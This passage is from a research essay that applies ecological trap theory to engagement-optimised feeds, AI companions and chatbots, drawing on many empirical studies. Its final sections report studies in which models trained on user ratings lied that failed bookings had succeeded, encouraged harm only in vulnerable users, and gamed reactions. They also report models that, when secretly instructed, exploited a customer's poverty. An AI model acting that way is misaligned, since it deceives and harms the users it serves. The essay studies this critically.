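It is less clear that participants who chose the AI got more help. Shi and colleagues used a language model to grade the AI's replies and found them equally empathic whether or not the participant had chosen it. Similar replies felt better to people who had chosen the AI, so their choice may have predicted only a feeling. Feeling understood is still a large part of what people want from emotional support, and if welfare is how good or bad a person feels, five better minutes are a real but small gain. Someone who cares about reflective preferences or objective goods would want to know what happened afterwards, such as whether the person went on to tell a friend, but Shi and colleagues did not find out.

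People also chose the AI partly by mistake, because they expected a stranger to be much more judgemental. After talking to a stranger, participants rated them 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. They had somewhat undervalued strangers, as birds undervalue good habitat that has too few shrubs. But strangers offered no more emotional support than people had expected, and those who had chosen the AI still had a worse time with a stranger than with the AI. Correcting their mistake would therefore probably not have reversed their preference.

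The five-minute conversation did change some people's preferences, though. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI picked the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. If such a short conversation can change preferences this much, they can't have been very firm, and measuring them before people have tried both options may give a different result from measuring them afterwards.

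A stranger is also a weak alternative. Most people with something on their mind would think first of a friend or partner, but participants in these two experiments couldn't choose one.

### A month with ChatGPT and a year with companions

Preferences also shift over longer periods. Shi and colleagues analysed a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could name both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those told to discuss personal topics, but didn't rise among those told to avoid such topics.

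In an earlier paper on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported that participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers assigned only the topic and whether people typed or talked. Participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, so some may have used it more because they were already lonely. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

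Companions have shown some clear benefits in trials. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for up to a week. It worked better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who used a companion designed for wellness also improved in mood and general wellbeing relative to students without it. In another study, however, people who texted a randomly assigned peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a companion, though meeting the peer briefly in person beforehand may have helped.

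These results are compatible because the studies compared companions with different alternatives. A companion seems to be a good choice for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone, and perhaps a poor one for someone who has a willing person to text. None of the studies measured which option people preferred, so they can't show whether people with someone to text would choose the companion anyway.

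The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them again at the end. People who still used chatbots intensively, confided in them or treated them as companions tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they also spent less time with others in person. The link was weak, as users who were one standard deviation higher in intensity of use at the start were only about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing a year later through continued use.

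Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions displace human company. But they measured time with other people and wellbeing in the same final survey, so low wellbeing could equally have led people to stay at home with the chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original users had also left the study by then, and they may have differed from those who stayed. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so at least some users can stop.

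### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more surprising results from a trial of ordinary ChatGPT users. The researchers modelled the trial on the Facebook experiments and recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. About half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for lapses on other devices.

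Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which would take a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also met more people face to face, felt better supported, and worked about as many hours as before. There was no clear effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the others. They said they were using AI less, although the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference.

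One possible reason why people who mostly use ChatGPT for practical tasks were less lonely without it is that they turned to other people instead. Some said they had asked a relative for a recipe, for instance, or colleagues for ideas. Only 7.7% of their written answers mentioned this, and about 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. But the explanation fits the trap model well. When someone decides between asking ChatGPT and asking a colleague, they probably think about which will give the better answer faster. They often choose ChatGPT, and may be right to if only the answer matters. But they don't consider the conversation they would have had with the colleague, and they don't notice missing a single one.

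If this is a trap, optimising for approval isn't necessarily the cause. An assistant that never flattered anyone would reduce people's need to ask colleagues just as much, and the better its answers, the more of those conversations it would replace.

The trial's evidence is tentative for several reasons. The effect on loneliness was only moderately significant (P = 0.028). About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which could have distorted the comparison even though the researchers adjusted for it. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have deliberately spent more time with people. However, nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain, so a complete break might have had a larger effect.

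The trial also provides little evidence of what people lost. Working hours stayed the same, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much people got done or how well. Someone who felt slightly less lonely without the assistant but missed a deadline might reasonably want it back. As in the Facebook trials, the researchers admitted only people who would give up the service for a modest payment, here $40 a week, so anyone who felt unable to work without AI probably did not take part.

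### How the evidence scores

The table applies the three criteria from ecology. In each row, the first option is the suspected trap.

| Options compared | Do people prefer the first? | How do they fare with it? | Is it a trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conversations with Claude or more careful ones | Unknown: users approve of risky ones, but nobody offered them both | Occasional visible harm, with no comparison | Not shown |
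| Sycophantic assistant or critical one | Probably: higher ratings, but no direct choice | Less willing to make amends; welfare not measured | Not shown |
| Sycophantic assistant or neutral one | Yes, after a short trial | Slightly less satisfied with social life; no difference in mood | Possibly, on one measure |
| AI or a stranger, for emotional support | Yes, for about two-thirds | Those who chose AI had a better conversation with it | No, at least for the first five minutes |
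| Companion or a solitary activity | Not measured | Less lonely for up to a week | Evidence points against it |
| Companion or texting a peer | Not measured | More lonely, in one study | Not shown |
| Using AI assistants or going without | Probably, since they use them daily | Slightly lonelier; no clear difference in mood | Possibly, for loneliness |

The two rows marked "possibly" have different weaknesses. For going without AI, the main weakness is the evidence on welfare, since loneliness is only one of the things an assistant affects and probably not the one most people use it for. For the sycophantic assistant, there is no evidence linking the assistant people choose to how they fare with it. Ibrahim and colleagues have already built the three assistants, so they could test this by letting people try all three, recording which one each person wants, and then randomly assigning each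 person to one for several months. Shi and colleagues have shown that participants will accept an assignment that overrides their choice, though only for five minutes.

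## What does trap theory predict about who is caught and for how long?

Ecologists have also modelled how many animals settle in a trap once it exists, and whether the population dies out, lives on in the trap or comes to avoid it. Much of this depends on births and deaths, which have little to do with why people use an app. But some of it depends only on how individuals choose, and should apply to people as well.

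### How many animals settle in a trap

Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, modelled migratory birds choosing between two kinds of habitat. The number that settle in the more attractive kind depends on how common it is and how strongly the birds prefer it. Let *A* be its share of the available habitat, and let *g* be the probability that a bird would choose it if both kinds were equally common. Then

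probability of settling in it = *Ag* / (*Ag* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *g*)).

Suppose *g* = 0.8. If the attractive habitat makes up half of the landscape, 80% of birds settle in it. If it spreads to 80% of the landscape, 94% settle in it, even though their preference hasn't changed.

Now suppose that the attractive habitat is a trap. Each bird that settles there leaves an average of 0.90 birds in the next generation, compared with 1.07 for a bird that settles elsewhere. (These values are only an illustration. In most of their simulations, Fletcher and colleagues used a harsher trap, with a figure of about 0.83.)

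| Trap's share of the landscape | Birds that settle in it | Average number of successors per bird | Covariance of choice and fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.985 | −0.043 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.934 | −0.027 |
| 80% | 94% | 0.910 | −0.009 |

An average below 1 means the population is shrinking. With these numbers, it starts to shrink once the trap covers about 15% of the landscape.

The *covariance* in the last column measures how strongly choosing the trap is associated with low fitness. With two options, it is the share of birds inside the trap, times the share outside, times the difference in fitness. For the middle row, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.90 − 1.07), or about −0.027. Fletcher and colleagues treat a large negative covariance as evidence of a strong trap.

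However, the last two columns move in opposite directions as the trap spreads: the average bird does worse, but the covariance gets closer to zero. The covariance shrinks because fewer birds remain outside the trap for comparison, even though the trap harms each bird inside it as much as before. A small covariance can therefore mean either that a habitat is nearly harmless or that it has caught nearly every bird.

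The same would be true of an app. If 94% of people used it rather than 80%, a survey comparing users with non-users would need almost three times as many people to detect the same difference in welfare. Individuals would also find the difference harder to notice. If someone has ten friends who decide independently whether to use the app, the chance that all ten use it is 11% when 80% of people do and 55% when 94% do.

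### How fast a population can escape

The covariance also determines how quickly natural selection can draw a population out of a trap. Fletcher and colleagues work this out with the *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary genetics. If *w* is an individual's fitness and *z* records its choice (here, 1 for the trap and 0 for the other habitat), then

(average *w*) × (change in average *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

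The first term on the right is the effect of selection, which is negative for a trap because birds in the trap leave fewer offspring. The second term is the fitness-weighted average of how far offspring differ from their parents.

If all young birds settle in the same kind of habitat as their parents, the second term is zero. The share of birds in the trap then falls in one generation by 0.027/0.934, or about three percentage points, in the middle row of the table, and by one point in the bottom row. At these rates, the share would take about 8 generations to fall from 80% to 50%, and about 16 to fall from 94% to 50%.

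Young birds in the simulations copied their parents' habitat preferences imperfectly, and the amount of error was one of the strongest influences on whether a population survived. A moderate amount helps because some of the young then prefer the better habitat by chance, and selection can favour them.

### Habitats that decline and habitats that deceive

Fletcher and colleagues used simulations to compare two ways a trap can arise. Their landscapes started with very good habitat, which the birds preferred, and fairly good habitat. In a *degradation trap*, the very good habitat became bad but the birds still preferred it. In a *novel habitat trap*, land that the birds could not previously use became bad habitat that looked like the very good habitat. The two kinds of trap were equally large and equally bad. The researchers ran 37,500 simulations of each kind and followed the birds for 100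 years after the change.

Populations died out more often in degradation traps than in novel traps, mainly because a novel trap leaves the very good habitat intact, and the birds that still settle there keep the population going.

Degradation destroys good habitat as well as creating a trap, so Fletcher and colleagues repeated the comparison with the average quality of the landscape held equal. Degradation remained more dangerous, but the type of trap mattered much less. A good part of the original difference seems to have come from the loss of good habitat rather than from the deception.

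### Why small populations fare worst

A crowded population can survive a trap that would wipe out a sparse one. Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, explain this with two habitats in which each breeding site holds one pair. The birds prefer habitat A, which used to be better but has deteriorated. When there are many birds, A fills up and the latecomers have to settle in B, where they now do better. A small population fits entirely in A, so no birds are forced into B.

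In the simulations, habitat A deteriorated by 35%, and each year there was a 3% chance of a catastrophe that halved survival. More than half of the bird populations that kept preferring A died out within 200 years. When A deteriorated by 40%, about 90% died out. No population died out if the birds switched to habitat B at once, so there was always enough good habitat to support them.

Delibes, Gaona and Ferreras (2001), in *Effects of an Attractive Sink Leading into Maladaptive Habitat Selection*, modelled a population whose young leave good habitat whenever there is a vacancy in the trap. The population can survive with up to half of the landscape as a trap if the good habitat starts full, but only up to 23% if it starts at a quarter of its capacity. Near the limit, the trap draws animals out of the good habitat, so the number in the trap can rise for a while even as the total population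 declines. During that time, someone who counted only the animals in the trap would think the population was thriving.

The two effects carry over to people differently. Crowding can't push anyone out of a feed, because a feed never fills up. Every user is therefore like Kokko and Sutherland's birds at low density and gets the option they prefer. Draining can happen without any births or deaths if the better option depends on other people taking part. For example, a choir of 60 can survive losing ten singers to evenings at home on their phones, but a choir of 15 might have to close. The app's user figures would still look healthy, as the count of animals in a trap does.

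### Traps across a landscape

Real landscapes contain many patches of different quality, and animals move between them. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, simulated networks of 3 to 50 patches and turned some patches into traps by making them more attractive and reducing survival or breeding there. They started with 3,000 combinations of settings and kept 2,688, dropping those that had no working traps or in which the population would have shrunk even without them.

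In Hale and colleagues' model, traps reduced the population's growth rate in almost every case, typically by about 45%. They did most harm when they made up a large share of the patches, were very attractive and greatly reduced the fitness of animals that settled in them. Attractiveness lowered the growth rate but made little difference to how long the population was likely to last. The damage grew with the share of patches that were traps, and there was no threshold below which the population was safe. Earlier models had suggested that there was one, such as 30% of the habitat for migratory songbirds.

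Two of their other results bear on who is caught. Animals that range widely suffered more, apparently because they came across more traps. Species that survive and breed well in ordinary habitat also suffered more, because they had more to lose. The second result makes sense for people even when births and deaths aren't involved, since those with the best alternatives lose the most by choosing a worse one.

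In rare cases, traps helped, mainly when they were attractive but only slightly harmful and lay between good patches, so that animals used them as stepping stones. A video app that takes up an hour a day but introduces someone to a local climbing club might work the same way.

### Five predictions about users

The table lists five predictions that follow from this work or the ecology behind it. None of these ecologists was writing about people, so applying the predictions to users is an extension.

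| Prediction | Does it depend on death and reproduction? |
|---|---|
| A good service that declines does more damage than an equally bad new one | Extinction does, but losing the best option doesn't |
| People spend more time on engagement-optimised services when these make up more of their options | No |
| Hurry and poor condition change who falls into a trap | No |
| Early exposure shapes later preferences | The preference doesn't, but one way of correcting it does |
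| People who use several cues are harder to trap | No |

### When a good service gets worse

The decline of a good service should do more harm overall than the arrival of a bad new product, even though no users die from the decline. Users of the declining service lose the best option they had, and even those who leave have to settle for the second best, whereas a new product leaves the old options in place.

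A service that degrades may also hold people for longer, though this doesn't follow from Fletcher and colleagues' model. In their simulations, preferences changed faster after degradation because selection against them was stronger. Users aren't subject to that kind of selection, and those who correctly judged a service to be good may stop checking whether it still is, like birds that settle in a sprayed wood because its leaves are still green.

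In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered Google users money, in most cases $10, to use Bing for two weeks. For a random half of the $10 group, a browser extension deliberately made Bing's results worse by reversing their order on every page. These people rated the results as less relevant, and Bing as a worse search engine, than the others did. Yet Bing's share of users was only 3.4 percentage points lower among them, and the estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be zero or a drop of about nine points. Users apparently noticed the problem more than they acted on it. But Bing was new to most of them and they were being paid, so the experiment shows little about how people react when a service they have relied on for years gets worse.

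Subscriptions provide better evidence that people stay with something after it has stopped being worth it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment-card records to study ten popular services. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to enter new details to keep a subscription, which forces a decision. Cancellations are about four times as high in those months as in others, Klopack said in an interview for the Reynolds Center's *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia*. If inattention is the cause, it raises the sellers' revenue from existing subscribers by 87% on average. The services changed little during the study, but their value to particular customers fell. The records therefore show how people respond when a service becomes less valuable to them, but not how they respond when the service itself gets worse.

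People disagree about whether the big platforms have declined at all. In 2025 a US federal court rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. The commission had argued that Facebook and Instagram got worse as they showed more ads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court found that the apps had continuously improved. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the court also didn't believe users would prefer the versions from ten years ago.

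This is evidence against the simple account that platforms win users and then let the product get worse. It is weaker evidence about traps, because the court was assessing the apps' quality as products, and partly what users would prefer. An app could improve by that standard every year and still leave people worse off than their other options would.

A company could test the prediction by giving a slightly worse version of its service to random samples of long-standing users and newcomers. If people keep using a service because they formed a good opinion of it in the past, the long-standing users should stay longer than the newcomers.

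### When most of the options are optimised

The settlement formula contains no births or deaths, so it applies directly to someone deciding how to spend a spare hour. Suppose they have five options, four of which are optimised for engagement, with *g* = 0.8 for those four. They would choose an optimised option 94% of the time. Deleting one of the four would lower this only to 92%, because three remain. Adding a plain option to the original five would lower it to 89%.

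There is good evidence that the largest platforms are close substitutes. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes the judge in the Meta case, James Boasberg, as writing that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had "evolved to have nearly identical" features. *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes evidence from the case that when one service had an outage, or when researchers paid people to use it less, much of their time moved to the others. The trials in which people left Facebook or Instagram and spent most of the freed time on other apps also support this.

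This may be one reason why leaving a single platform improves people's mood so little. In the formula, leaving one app would not remove most of the harm, even if every app were a trap. But the small improvement is equally consistent with the apps being nearly harmless. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove all the optimised options for some people and only one for others. If removing them all helps much more than the sum of the benefits from removing each one separately, the share of optimised options matters.

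The hard part is deciding what counts as an option. A bird can settle only in habitat it comes across, and the formula assumes that it comes across each kind in proportion to how common it is. But a person can seek out something rare, and someone who has already arranged to go for a walk isn't choosing at random from a list of apps. For people, the formula should probably use an option's share of the things that come to mind when they sit down on the sofa.

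### Choosing in a hurry

Citing earlier research, Hale and colleagues suggest that animals in poor condition or short of time become less choosy and so more likely to select traps. They didn't include this in their simulations, and under the settlement formula it can't be true of every animal.

If being less choosy means that *g* moves towards 0.5, the effect depends on what the animal preferred to begin with. In a landscape that is half trap, an animal that mostly avoids the trap (*g* = 0.2) settles there 20% of the time, which rises to 40% if hurry raises *g* to 0.4. But becoming less choosy protects an animal that prefers the trap (*g* = 0.8). If hurry lowers its *g* to 0.6, it settles there 60% of the time instead of 80%.

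For people, the more plausible danger is that hurry changes which cues they use. They can see at once how appealing a feed looks, but remembering how they felt after the last three evenings on it takes some effort. If tired or rushed people don't make that effort, *g* rises and more of them fall into the trap, including some who usually avoid it. The two accounts make different predictions about people who already prefer the feed, so an experiment could test which is right by giving some people ten seconds to choose and others ten minutes.

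The office workers who chose less healthy snacks when they were probably hungry fit the second account, though their choice had nothing to do with a feed. Subscriptions are a more distant parallel, since they involve forgetting to cancel rather than choosing badly. In an earlier version of their paper, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) estimated more inattention among customers who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treated as a sign of low financial sophistication. These customers may also have been short of money, but that is a different condition from being tired or lonely. Heavy chatbot users in the month-long trial ended up lonelier, but they may have been lonelier to begin with.

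### What people get used to early

Many animals prefer the kind of habitat they grew up in. In Kokko and Sutherland's simulations, this preference always prevented extinction, and a mild preference worked almost as well as perfect knowledge of the two habitats. It works because good habitat produces more young, so being born somewhere is evidence that the place is good.

In Hale and colleagues' simulations, too, a preference for familiar habitat usually weakened the effect of traps but sometimes made them worse. They mention the common loon, a diving bird, which in Wisconsin chooses lakes like the one where it hatched even when other lakes produce more and healthier chicks.

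In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) watched a similar trap emerge among spider mites, which are tiny plant pests. Mites raised on cucumber chose cucumber more often than mites raised on tomato did, but even the tomato-raised mites leaned towards cucumber during most of the experiment, so early experience wasn't the only influence. They bred 12 populations on tomato for ten generations. In four of them, they kept only the mites that chose tomato in each generation, which should have created a preference for tomato, but none appeared. At the start, the mites reproduced about equally well on both plants. By the end, they reproduced better on tomato but still tended to choose cucumber.

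Mortier and Bonte expect a trap caused by early experience to fade. Some animals end up in the better habitat by accident and have more offspring, which grow up there and prefer it. A genetic preference with little variation for selection to act on could last much longer.

This correction works only through reproduction. A teenager who grows up with a feed that serves them badly will not have fewer children as a result, and the next group of teenagers will start with whatever is on their phones. A preference that people form early could therefore last longer than the same kind of preference in mites, unless people learn from their own experience or from each other.

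There is some evidence that exposure changes what adults prefer. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of the users who accepted money to try Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when the payments ended. Asked why, 66% of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons). The first reason suggests that exposure corrected a mistake, and the second that it created a habit. Someone who has spent five minutes talking to an AI is also more likely to want to talk to one next time.

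These were short experiments with adults, however, and growing up with a product may have different effects. To test this, a school system about to introduce an assistant could give a plainer version to a random half of its schools, and researchers could later offer all the pupils both versions. If early exposure matters, pupils in each group should tend to prefer the version they started with, even if the other one serves them better.

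### Using more than one cue

Hale and colleagues suggest, again without simulating it, that an animal that uses several cues should be harder to fool, because all of the cues would have to mislead it. Suppose that a bad option passes each of two checks 30% of the time. Someone who accepts only options that pass both will accept 9% of bad options if the checks fail independently. If the checks always fail together, the figure is 30%, the same as with one check.

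A cautious user who requires an option to pass both checks will avoid more traps but also pass up more services that would have helped, as a bird passes up good habitat with too few shrubs. If a good option passes each check 90% of the time, it passes both only 81% of the time, assuming again that the checks are independent.

With AI assistants, the checks may well fail together, because training on ratings can raise warmth, fluency and confidence at once, even though they seem like separate signs of a good answer. Users of the sycophantic assistant described it as objective about as often as users of the critical assistant described theirs, so apparent objectivity did not protect them from flattery. A better second check would be something the training doesn't affect, such as whether last week's advice worked or what a colleague thinks of it.

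People also have to use the second cue once they have it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic assistant may have let the feeling of being understood outweigh their doubts about how useful its advice was. Researchers could test this by showing some users, just before they choose, their earlier ratings of how useful each assistant's advice turned out to be. If several cues protect people, these users should be less likely than the others to choose the assistant that serves them worse.

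### How long people stay caught

Ecological models tend to treat a trap as permanent for the individuals inside it. Stojanovic, Webb and colleagues point out in *Extending ecological trap theory to account for mobile animals in dynamic environments* that this assumption doesn't fit nomadic animals, which move on when conditions change. People are more like nomads than nesting birds in this respect, because they can leave an app on any day. How long they stay should depend on how often they reconsider and whether, when they do, they can tell that they would be better off elsewhere.

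Einav and colleagues' estimates suggest how slow the first step can be. In their inattention model, subscribers have an average 18% chance each month of actively considering whether to renew, except when a new card forces them to. At that rate, more than half would reconsider within four months, but 9% would not have done so after a year. For the service with the least attentive customers, the chance was 4% a month, so 61% would not have reconsidered after a year.

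The search-engine experiment produced a similar pattern. Allcott and colleagues paid one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Of those who accepted, 60% were still using it after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people in this group why they had kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine.

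These people may have lost very little by staying with Bing, since many users have only a weak preference between Google and Bing. When offered $1, 31% of Google users switched to Bing for two weeks. People might reconsider sooner if they were losing more. They also see a feed every day, whereas a subscription renews automatically, so they have more occasions to ask whether the feed is worth it. But they can compare the feed only with something they still do or remember, and that becomes harder the longer they have used it and the fewer people they know who don't.

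## What changes when the trap is designed and keeps adapting to its users?

A road polarises light in the same way whether or not mayflies land on it. A feed or chatbot changes in response to its users, because its operator records what they do and uses the record to decide what to show them next. This lets the operator fit the cue to each person and keep searching for stronger cues. Unlike a road, a feed or chatbot can also change what its users prefer.

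### A search for whatever works

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at Meta, whose stated goal was to increase engagement with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025 and released eight of them to the public. For each new version, it sampled recent conversations, had trained annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, and used the rankings to train a preference model. Other models predicted from real users' behaviour whether someone would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team retrained the chatbot using these predictions, tested it on randomly chosen users for seven days, and then repeated the process.

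Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one of the team's two measures. The characters also went from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, so users may have chatted more because the product had improved. A week of engagement data can't show whether this was the reason or the product had only become harder to stop using.

Whether such a search helps users depends on how appeal and value are correlated across the versions a company could release. Suppose appeal and value both follow a bell curve, and the company tries ten candidates and keeps the most appealing. The winner will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in appeal. If the correlation between appeal and value is 0.5, the winner will also be about 0.8 standard deviations better than average for users. If the correlation is −0.2, it will be about 0.3 standard deviations worse.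 A road builder who pays no attention to mayflies is in effect picking one candidate at random, and might pick a pale surface that attracts none. When a company searches for appeal, the outcome for users, good or bad, depends much less on luck. The correlation can also change as the search continues, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, where increasingly moreish content first helped users and then harmed them.

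Chat logs suggest that a system optimised for longer conversations might come to favour romantic replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also preceded longer conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may be more likely to bring it up. In either case, a model trained on these logs to predict long conversations would score romantic replies highly, whereas a live test would favour them only if they kept people talking.

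### Goats, cuckoos and feeds

Wildlife managers sometimes set ecological traps deliberately to control pests, as *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) describes. On three of the Galápagos islands, managers removed more than 230,000 feral goats that were damaging native wildlife. Hunters on foot and in helicopters killed about 99% of them, but the last few were hard to find. So the managers caught some females, fitted them with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" joined other goats, and hunters followed the signal and shot their companions. To draw out the wariest males, the managers then created "Mata Hari goats" by sterilising some of the females and giving them hormones that kept them in heat. Robertson and colleagues class the Judas goat as an equal-preference trap, because other goats found it as attractive as any companion, and the Mata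 Hari goat as a severe trap.

People who set traps also have to stop animals from learning to avoid them. Robertson and colleagues suggest combining several cues, or varying them over time and between places. A feed does something similar without anyone planning it. When a user tires of one kind of post, its predicted engagement falls and the feed ranks another kind first.

Robertson and colleagues also combined 27 papers on accidental traps to see which kinds harm animals most. Traps that formed because a poor option became more attractive did more damage than other traps. Optimising for engagement also works by making an option more attractive, so this result is a reason for concern, although it comes from a small and varied set of animals. Severe traps did more harm on average than equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this difference is less certain.

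Mimics and parasites are a closer match in another respect, because their cues change in response to the animals they exploit. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, which then raises the cuckoo chick in place of its own young. Warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs leave more offspring, and so do cuckoos whose eggs pass for the warbler's. Over many generations, this selection has made the eggs look alike without any cuckoo planning it. In the same way, different lineages of cuckoo have come to specialise in different hosts and lay eggs to match, which is a slow form of personalisation.

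| | Who gains by attracting others? | Does the cue adapt? | Does the gain depend on the welfare of those attracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt road | Nobody | No | No |
| Mata Hari goat | Wildlife managers | Only if the managers change it | No, since the aim is to kill them |
| Cuckoo | The cuckoo | Yes, over generations | Partly, since cuckoos need hosts in later years |
| Feed or chatbot | The operator | Yes, within days or even minutes | Partly, since users may quit |

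Robertson and colleagues distinguish accidental traps from mimicry and other deception, in which one animal transmits false information to another. They add that a trap becomes a form of deception when people set it on purpose. A feed doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its operator wants to attract people, but someone who enjoys a funny video for what it is hasn't been deceived. Deception is a better description of an assistant's flattery when the user mistakes it for an outside opinion.

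### What developers meant by "hooking"

Some people who build recommenders themselves describe them as traps. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) reports on fieldwork from 2011 to 2016 among developers of music recommenders in the United States. One developer, whom Seaver calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio company and said his job was to make sure the music was "awesome". He also said that in a new listener's first week, before the company had enough data to personalise anything, it played hits to keep them coming back: "I'm just trying to get you hooked."

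This way of talking was fairly new. In the 1990s, researchers built recommenders to help people find things in large catalogues, and judged them by how accurately they predicted users' ratings. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut its prediction error by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm, partly because its business was moving from posting DVDs to streaming. Researchers had also found that, beyond a certain point, more accurate predictions didn't make users more satisfied. Companies turned to what Seaver calls *captivation metrics*, such as the number of daily users and the length of their visits. They took a user's continued presence as a sign of satisfaction, so Mike saw no contradiction in saying that he was both serving his listeners and trying to get them addicted.

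Seaver explains this using the anthropology of animal traps. Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, wrote in 1900 that a hunter has to know what an animal eats, likes and fears, and build this knowledge into the trap. The animal then springs the trap by behaving as the hunter expected. Seaver concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether a recommender persuades people or coerces them, because traps have always worked somewhere between the two.

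These are not traps in the ecologists' sense, however, because users who are retained may be enjoying themselves. The fieldwork is good evidence that developers aimed to retain people, but it doesn't show whether listeners would have been better off with something else.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Mason's hunter studied a species, whereas a chatbot can respond to clues about the particular person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible consequences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already made fairly safe, on ratings from users played by a second language model. In each of several rounds, they trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

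They did this in four settings where honest or careful answers might earn poor ratings, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them. It told the user that a failed flight booking had succeeded. It agreed with extreme political views. It played down the risks when people were unsure whether to try something harmful, and it encouraged people who already wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

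In the last of these settings, the researchers made only some users reward encouragement. The text introducing these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the rest appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but it learned to treat the two groups differently because this earned the best ratings overall.

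Harm of this kind would be very hard to find in an average. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation (SD) and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, too small for most trials to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the problem in Williams and colleagues' models. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead.

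The experiments show what a model can learn from ratings if some users reward harmful behaviour, but the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The models were also small and are now old. Later studies have tested parts of the result with real users or newer models.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began saying goodbye needlessly. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one,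 so the share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The model had learned a shallow trick that a company hoping to prolong conversations would not want.

Newer models can exploit a user's vulnerability if their instructions give them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played customer-service assistants. The researchers first found out which of two options each model would recommend, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund every time, but with it, the assistant cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

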